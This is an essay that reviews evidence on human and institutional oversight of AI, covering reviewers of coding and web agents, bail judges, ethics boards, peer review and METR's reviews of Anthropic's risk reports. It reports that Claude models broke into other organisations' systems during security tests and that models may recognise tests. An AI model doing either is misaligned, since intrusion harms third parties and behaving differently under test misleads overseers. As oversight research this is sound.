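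The check does not help if people disagree about what counts as harm. If some board members think a model that flatters its users is dangerous and others think it is merely annoying, they will disagree about which releases were successes. The evaluator can report how often the board was right by each side's standard, but she can't combine the two figures into one measure of accuracy without taking a side.

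## Does a person who checks an AI's decisions make them more accurate?

Many studies have measured how often people are right when they check an AI system's output case by case. Governments began to require this kind of first-degree oversight before most of that evidence existed. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Policymakers often appealed to rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that human oversight protects either.

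Green found two flaws in these policies. Most research suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies asked of them. Requiring human oversight could therefore do harm, because it let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green proposed that an agency should have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Whether an agency could produce such evidence would depend a great deal on who does the checking and what they check.

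### When the AI is better than its reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but the result depended heavily on which was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 in Hedges' g when people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

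In one experiment, people did two tasks and saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made 27 mistakes for every 100 birds, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more mistakes than they corrected. They used the evidence poorly, because they could have scored 73% by copying the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

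If that is right, oversight will become less useful as AI systems come to outperform their reviewers, unless the reviewers' role changes. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but with only four results, the difference could easily be due to chance.

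The average loss is clearer in some sets of studies than in others. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 analysis of generative AI, which covers almost entirely different experiments from their 2024 analysis, again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

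### Judges who override risk scores

Many of the people in these experiments were online workers or students with little at stake, whereas bail judges are professionals who make such decisions every day. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention, and the judge may override it. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that first published the paper.

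By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. This provides a standard for judging decisions that doesn't depend on how they were made, but a judge might override the algorithm because she thinks the city should release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 defendants out of 100, they compare those 70 with the 70 who had the lowest risk scores. If more of the defendants she released go on to commit misconduct, she is worse at predicting it than the algorithm.

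Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the researchers can estimate it because the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Defendants whom a strict judge detains resemble some of those whom a lenient judge releases, so the behavior of those released shows roughly how the detained defendants would have behaved.

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its usual level. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

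The judges had the information the algorithm used and more, so missing evidence cannot explain the poor results. The better and worse judges used that information in much the same way but differed in how they used the rest. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, although that case was almost irrelevant to the next defendant's risk.

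The right to override the algorithm therefore improved some judges' decisions and worsened those of most others. The better judges were similar to the others in years of experience and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To identify the better judges, the city would have had to look at their results. These figures come from one city and one algorithm, and a worse algorithm would be easier to beat.

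Judges may follow an algorithm's recommendation without checking it. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks this fits the idea that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a judge might follow a recommendation that hasn't changed her mind about the defendant.

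### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent, which carries out a task of many steps by itself, may give a person much more to check than a single risk score, such as a long program or a record of dozens of web pages. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each oversee a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied automatic tests in two, and had a "silent" defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed those tests. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

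Every program with a silent defect would have stayed wrong without a reviewer. People fixed 28 of 71 (39%), so their review did help on these tasks. But they often didn't realise they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures for which they gave a rating.

One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect and counted where the 43 failures occurred.

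| What went wrong | Defects |
|---|---|
| The person never produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 34 |
| The person produced the evidence but misread it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The code and the requirements were on the screen the whole time, so by the strict standard of what the information allows, people used it poorly, even though most of these failures look like missing evidence. The table is more useful than the label for designing a review procedure, because it suggests that reviewers need more help deciding what to test than interpreting the results.

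Telling people to check more would probably not be enough. Participants did some extra checking on about 92% of these tasks in the first round of the experiment and 91% in the second, yet the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had seen their results between the rounds, and their checks became better targeted. Experience also helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was overseeing well. Time was a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed.

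The 39% figure is not enough to show whether review would help in ordinary programming. If an agent writes correct code 90% of the time, reviewers who fix 39% of its errors improve accuracy only if they break fewer than about 4.3% of its correct programs.

A better display might make errors easier to spot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of its steps with screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

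The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to supporting screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

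For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the original. People made 48 judgements with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

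Checking improved accuracy with either display, since someone who accepted every answer would have been right only half the time. But the new display did not meaningfully improve accuracy over the old one. The published averages imply that people spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements with the new one came from rejecting fewer right answers. People also found errors faster with the new display, but were more confident about the ones they missed.

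The evidence given to participants was partly at fault. An agent's record shows what it did, but not any better sources it failed to open. The researchers also filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. However, participants could read the full record and search the web themselves, so they also made poor use of the information available to them.

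Neither experiment covers everything that overseers do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Besides reviewing finished code, the developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. These earlier steps could prevent mistakes that a test of final review alone would not count. But some developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, which would let through any defect the tests missed.

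Short experiments may also make reviewers look better than they would be after a year in the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and those who no longer do the work themselves get less practice at recognising errors. This position paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how quickly reviewers get worse.

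### Why the law students did better

The most encouraging recent result comes from debt cases. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, a court can order payment by "default judgment", but its staff should first check that the claim meets legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether.

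They then trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. In half of the reviews, the student had an AI assistant that labeled each of seven requirements as met or not met and quoted the passages it relied on. Reviews with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
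|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Much of this success comes from the choice of baseline. The AI was more accurate than the students on every requirement, so students who just copied it would have gained 4.3 of the 5.3 points. The students' checking added only about one point to the AI's accuracy alone, and that difference was not statistically significant.

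Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI's mistakes. The AI made 7.3 mistakes per 100 decisions, so the students must have fixed at least 3.7. The net gain was only one correct decision per 100, so they must also have spoiled nearly three correct recommendations. To improve on an AI this accurate, a reviewer has to be almost 13 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and the students seem to have only just managed it.

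Even so, they avoided the large loss that is typical when people work with an AI that is better than they are. One likely reason is that everything they needed was in the case file. The students without AI had the same file, so their extra errors came from using the evidence poorly, mostly from missing facts scattered over about 55 pages. The assistant could take its users straight to the sentence that gave the date of the last payment. Its software also checked that each quotation appeared in the file, so the AI could not invent one.

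Checking an answer was therefore much quicker than finding it. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved this kind of search, cutting errors about the balance of the debt by 62%. It barely helped students compare the amount requested with the original complaint, perhaps because they already knew where to look.

Quotations alone can't explain the result, because people who checked the web agent with linked screenshots still missed almost half of its wrong answers. The web is open-ended, so a screenshot of one ticket price doesn't show whether another page has a cheaper ticket. The law students also had specific questions to answer, whereas the programmers had to work out what might be wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has varied these features one at a time.

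The students' assistant used GPT-4.1, which newer models now outperform. With a more accurate model, the one-point gain from the students' checking might disappear.

### What a less accurate reviewer can add

A reviewer who is usually less accurate than the AI can still improve its decisions if she has information it lacks. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer 70%. In one case out of five she has private information, such as what an applicant told her by phone, and is right 98% of the time. In the rest she is right 63% of the time. If she overrides the AI only when she has private information, the final decisions are right in 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.6% of cases. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to her own 70%. The best bail judges seem to have overridden selectively, in roughly the first way, while most of the others came closer to overriding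 at every disagreement.

A reviewer without private information can also help if her errors differ from the AI's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when this benefit is guaranteed. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity with some error. The person knows how the AI's estimates relate to her own, but not exactly how well they track the truth. If she knew that too, she could benefit from anything new in the AI's estimate. Since she doesn't, she needs a rule that helps across all the possibilities.

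Such a rule exists if the AI's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. With a negative correlation, the AI tends to be too low when the person is too high, so their errors partly cancel out. If the errors may be positively correlated, Byun and Wilder show that a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error).

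Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's error and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and error makes up 40% of the variance in the person's estimates, γ has to be below 0.2 for the AI to be sure to help. The more the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the better the AI or the worse the person must be to meet this condition.

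Byun and Wilder ask whether an AI improves on a person alone, but for oversight we need to know whether a person improves on an AI alone. A simpler calculation shows what a less accurate reviewer can add. Suppose neither is biased, the AI's average squared error is 1, and the reviewer's is 4, so her errors are typically twice as large. If we know how their errors are correlated, we can find the best weighted average of their estimates.

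| Correlation between their errors | Best weight for the reviewer | Average squared error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29% | 0.43 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 |

Giving the reviewer's judgment some positive weight improves accuracy only if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is below the AI's typical error divided by hers, which is 0.5 in this example. If their errors are uncorrelated, including her judgment can reduce the AI's squared error by a fifth, even though hers is four times as large.

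In real data, human and AI errors often overlap. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. At 0.96, the second forecaster makes nearly all the same mistakes as the first. This is a problem with the inputs, so better rules for weighing the two forecasts could do little to fix it.

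Asking the AI to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation for the social science experiments to −0.34. Combining its forecasts with the human ones then reduced the squared error by about 6%, even though the AI's own error was nearly seven times as large as that of the best predictions from the human forecasts. But of the twelve sets of instructions tried, only this one made the correlation negative. The result suggests choosing reviewers based on both their average accuracy and how much their mistakes differ from the AI's.

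### When the AI is far more reliable

If most reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, perhaps they should accept whatever a better AI decides. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this position AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a reliable AI should replace a user's own reasons for a belief. The main argument for it is that if the AI has a track record of being right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate.

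Lange rejects this view, partly because an AI's success can make it seem infallible, and people may assume that it has already considered everything they know. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis without understanding it also gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. Lange argues that an AI's output should instead count as one reason among others, though a weighty one. Users should normally defer to an AI with a proven record, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

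- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

According to Lange, this gives oversight an epistemic justification, separate from accountability or autonomy, because somebody has to notice when one of these situations arises. The account also requires experts to keep thinking, which Lange expects to protect their skills. That is less certain if Mitchell and colleagues are right that reviewers lose those skills through long use of AI, because requiring doctors to stay alert doesn't ensure that they will.

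The fourth situation is the hardest to identify. Bail judges always have some information the algorithm lacks, so nearly every override could qualify, yet most of the judges would have done better to defer. Lange is right that a good reasoner should not discard relevant evidence, but the track-record argument is stronger for people who weigh that evidence badly, and they may not know that they do. A reviewer's record of successful and unsuccessful overrides is a better guide to when she should override than her sense that she has noticed something important.

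Suppose an AI gets 99% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 206 times. The AI is right in 198 of these and the doctor in 8. If she can't tell which 8, she should accept the AI's diagnosis every time, as preemptionism recommends.

The doctor's opinion still matters, as Lange's view implies, because it affects how confident anyone should be in the AI's diagnosis. When the two agree, they are right 99.7% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 96% of the time. If the hospital ordered a further test for the 206 patients on whom they disagree, and the test were always accurate, it would correct all 8 of the AI's errors among them. Correct diagnoses would rise from 990 to 998 without the doctor ever overruling the AI. This works only if she reaches her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, because if she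 copies it they will never disagree and nobody will order the test.

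## Do review boards and outside reviewers judge AI systems correctly?

Bail judges make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can count their mistakes. A board that reviews whole AI systems makes far fewer decisions, so its accuracy is harder to measure. The earlier experiment comparing one reviewer with a panel of nine needed about 160 models in each group. A board that reviews ten models a year would take about 32 years to review enough for both groups.

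The correct answer is also often unknown or disputed, because a clean record may be due to luck and people disagree about what counts as harm. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from committees in other fields that judge many similar cases.

### Designing an AI ethics board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) ask how an AI company could set up a board that reduces the risks from its systems. They divide the problem into five choices.

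| Choice | Some of the options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, hear from whistleblowers | Which risks the board gets a chance to reduce |
| Legal structure | Part of the company or a separate organisation | A separate board is more independent, but an internal one can get information more easily |
| Membership | Who appoints members, how many there are, what they know | A larger board can cover more fields but finds it harder to reach decisions |
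| Decisions | The voting rule, and whether verdicts are binding | Managers can't simply ignore a binding verdict, but may be reluctant to agree to one |
| Resources | Time, money, staff, internal documents, outside experts | A board with too little information will miss risks |

Membership and resources mostly determine the board's inputs, while the voting rule is part of its procedure. Making verdicts binding is different because it gives wrong verdicts as much force as right ones, so it reduces risk only if the board judges better than the managers it overrules.

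Schuett and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and past cases rather than measurements. Nobody has randomly assigned different kinds of board to different companies, and the best-known cases show little about accuracy. In March 2019, for example, Google announced an external AI council of eight people, but employees objected to one member and Google dissolved the council about a week later, before it had judged anything.

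In 2022, a majority of the ethics board at Axon, the company that makes Tasers, advised against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The resignations seem to have prompted the pause, but nobody knows whether the board's advice was correct, because Axon never put the drones in schools.

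### Research ethics committees

Universities and hospitals have decades of experience with a similar institution. Before researchers can carry out most studies on people, a research ethics committee has to approve them. (In the United States it is usually called an institutional review board.)

Review boards can treat the same study very differently. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes seeking approval for one study at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it an expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have treated it the same way only 56% of the time. Seeking approval took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

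All 43 sites worked under the same federal rules and considered essentially the same study, so most of the variation must have come from committee members and local habits. But 42 sites let the study go ahead, so they agreed much more about whether to allow it than about how closely to review it.

Goldman and Katz (1982), in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, asked 22 committees at American universities to review three research plans with deliberate flaws, because a plan with no serious problems can't show whether committees notice problems. The committees were inconsistent in both their decisions and their reasons. Their study comes closer to a test of accuracy because Goldman and Katz knew what was wrong with each plan.

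Such tests are rare. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found plenty of evidence that American review boards vary, but almost none on how well they protect study participants.

Even a perfectly consistent ethics committee might be a poor judge of AI research. US federal rules tell committees not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. If researchers wanted to test whether an AI model can teach beginners to grow a dangerous virus, the committee would consider whether the volunteers might get hurt in the laboratory, but not whether somebody might later use the published results to start an epidemic. A team that trains a model on public web pages may not need approval, because the rules cover only research on human subjects.

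The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, adds in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that many committees lack the expertise and resources to review AI projects, and that they struggle with harms that emerge as a project develops.

Stanford University tried to fill this gap with a separate review of harm to society, described in *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). Applicants for certain AI research grants had to explain how their work might harm society and what they would do about it, and they received the money only after discussing this with a panel from several disciplines. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. These are the researchers' own accounts, and they can't show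 whether the review made the projects safer.

### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, offers a cleaner test, because its organisers have twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment in 2014, analysed it again in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees reached these decisions on 166 papers:

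| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, fewer than the 39% or so expected if each had accepted the same number of papers at random. But each committee still turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*. In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had repeated the process. The analysis also suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary.

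Both committees read the same papers and followed the same rules, and the organisers drew their members from the same pool of reviewers. Their disagreement therefore measures noise, which is how much the decision on a paper depends on who reviews it. To measure what the procedure contributes, the organisers would have to change the rules for one committee, for example by not letting its reviewers discuss the papers.

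The overall rate of agreement can also hide how arbitrary the rarer verdict is. Suppose two release boards judge the same 100 models and each blocks 10, but only 5 models are on both lists. The boards agree on 90 of the 100 models, yet the second board approved half of the models that the first one blocked.

If every paper had a correct verdict, the 2014 committees were wrong at least 13% of the time on average, which is half their rate of disagreement. But less disagreement doesn't always mean more accuracy. Suppose two boards make independent mistakes and each judge 90% of models correctly. They will disagree on 18% of models. Now suppose another two boards rely on the same misleading test, so they never disagree, but they judge only 75% of models correctly. A study that measured only agreement would rank the second pair higher.

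To measure accuracy independently of the reviewers' judgments, Cortes and Lawrence looked at how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Papers with higher reviewer scores had more citations among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among the accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Citations are a debatable measure of quality, since a fashionable paper may attract more than a correct one. The result is still mildly encouraging for release boards, whose main task is to identify the bad cases, although dangerous models are harder to recognise than weak papers.

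### METR's verdict on Anthropic

The most detailed public record of outsiders judging an AI company's safety case comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has no vote on whether a company releases a model, but it publishes reviews of companies' safety arguments, including several reviews of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through all their behaviour without Anthropic having noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The section also includes an assessment of this argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

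In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. They thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

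These reasons matter more than the verdict. If the models are safe because they can't do much harm, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. The reassurance might last longer if Anthropic had shown that the models were well aligned.

The doubt about detection also limits how much anyone can learn from Anthropic's conclusion. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. Anthropic's methods produce a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After such a finding, the outsider should be only 84% sure that the risk is low. If the methods produced that finding in just 10% of high-risk cases, the outsider could be 97% sure.

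METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful reader who had only the public version could have overrated the monitoring.

### What came from access and what from analysis

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had more evidence than the public, but Anthropic had written the report and chosen the examples in it. However well they analysed the report, its quality limited how accurate they could expect to be.

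Their lower opinion of the monitoring came mainly from the access they had. Their doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk probably came more from their analysis, because the public version gives grounds for it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had raised this problem in March, when it disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

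The two contributions are easier to separate in a review that METR (2026) published in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the answers too hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

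METR eventually agreed with Anthropic because of evidence outside Anthropic's argument. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. Analysis had shown that Anthropic's argument was too weak, but this new evidence showed that the conclusion was probably right. Because the final verdicts matched, anyone who compared only those might have concluded that the review added nothing.

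The review also improved the evidence for later readers. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, and METR had no remaining objection, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to how the revised version would present the evidence.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to review another section of the August report, on the automation of AI research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic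 risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

Access clearly mattered here, since outsiders can't see how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. But the October and November reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access helped. A better test would give one METR team the public report, a second the internal report and a third all the data. Differences between the teams' verdicts would show the effect of access. If Anthropic's own staff judged the same three sets of material, differences between their verdicts and METR's would show what outside reviewers contribute. Judging which verdicts were correct would still require a known answer.

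Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers begin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident without METR's analysis, but might have missed it if it had not agreed to share the transcripts.

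### Can METR afford to disagree?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and can lose any authority the company gives it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

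Most of this concerns power and independence, but it could affect accuracy too. A reviewer who fears losing access may soften a criticism, and one who spends every day with a company's researchers may come to share their assumptions. METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the worry about softened criticism. They are little evidence against the worry about shared assumptions, because people rarely notice the assumptions they share.

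Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review. That is reassuring about this review, but nobody knows whether Anthropic would have allowed a much more damaging one.

In November, Anthropic redacted a good deal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR's access therefore gave it better evidence but made it harder for others to judge how well METR had used that evidence.

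METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in at least four reviews, starting with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These verdicts may well be correct, but a reviewer who agreed whatever the evidence would have the same record, so the verdicts alone can't show that METR would recognise a high risk. One way to test this would be to give METR a realistic but invented report with a serious flaw planted in it, much as Goldman and Katz did with ethics committees.

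### Judging safety research

Reviewers also have to decide which safety research is worth doing, and AI systems may soon take over some of that work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can make these decisions. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Researchers who disagreed discussed their scores and could then revise them. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal.

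The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would do so 77% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Fable 5 was closer to chance than to the estimated human rate.

With only 92 pairs, luck makes a large difference. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 19 times out of 20. Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range, and the researchers' estimated 77% is well outside it.

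A more basic difficulty is that the "right" answers are themselves expert judgements. Suppose the experts chose the better proposal in 80 pairs out of 100, and a model agreed with them on 60. The model could have chosen the better proposal in anywhere from 40 to 80 pairs. At best, the experts were right about all 60 of those pairs and the model was right about the 20 that the experts got wrong, so it did as well as they did. At worst, 20 of the 60 agreements were shared mistakes, and the model was right about only the other 40.

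Baig and colleagues say they use human judgement as the ground truth because nothing better is available for questions this hard to verify. They tried to raise agreement among the researchers by having them discuss disagreements and by removing uncertain judgements. Discussion may correct oversights and make the labels more accurate, or it may let the more persuasive person win and only make the labels more uniform. Removing uncertain judgements probably leaves the easier pairs, but even on these, a typical researcher would disagree with nearly a quarter of the labels.

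The results look very different when experiments can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed a series of experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system, the same for every model, wrote the code, so a model could not do better just by writing better code. Sherburn compared how much computing each model needed with the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem.

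The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. Its score depended on how good its experiments' results were, not on whether experts preferred the experiments.

Despite this contrast, the experts behind TASTE may still be right. Sherburn's models were given a problem to solve, whereas Baig's had to judge which of two projects was more worthwhile before either had started. A model could be very good at the first task and poor at the second. Researchers could check the TASTE labels by carrying out both proposals in some of the pairs, but for work meant to prevent harm from future AI systems, they might have to wait years to learn which was better.
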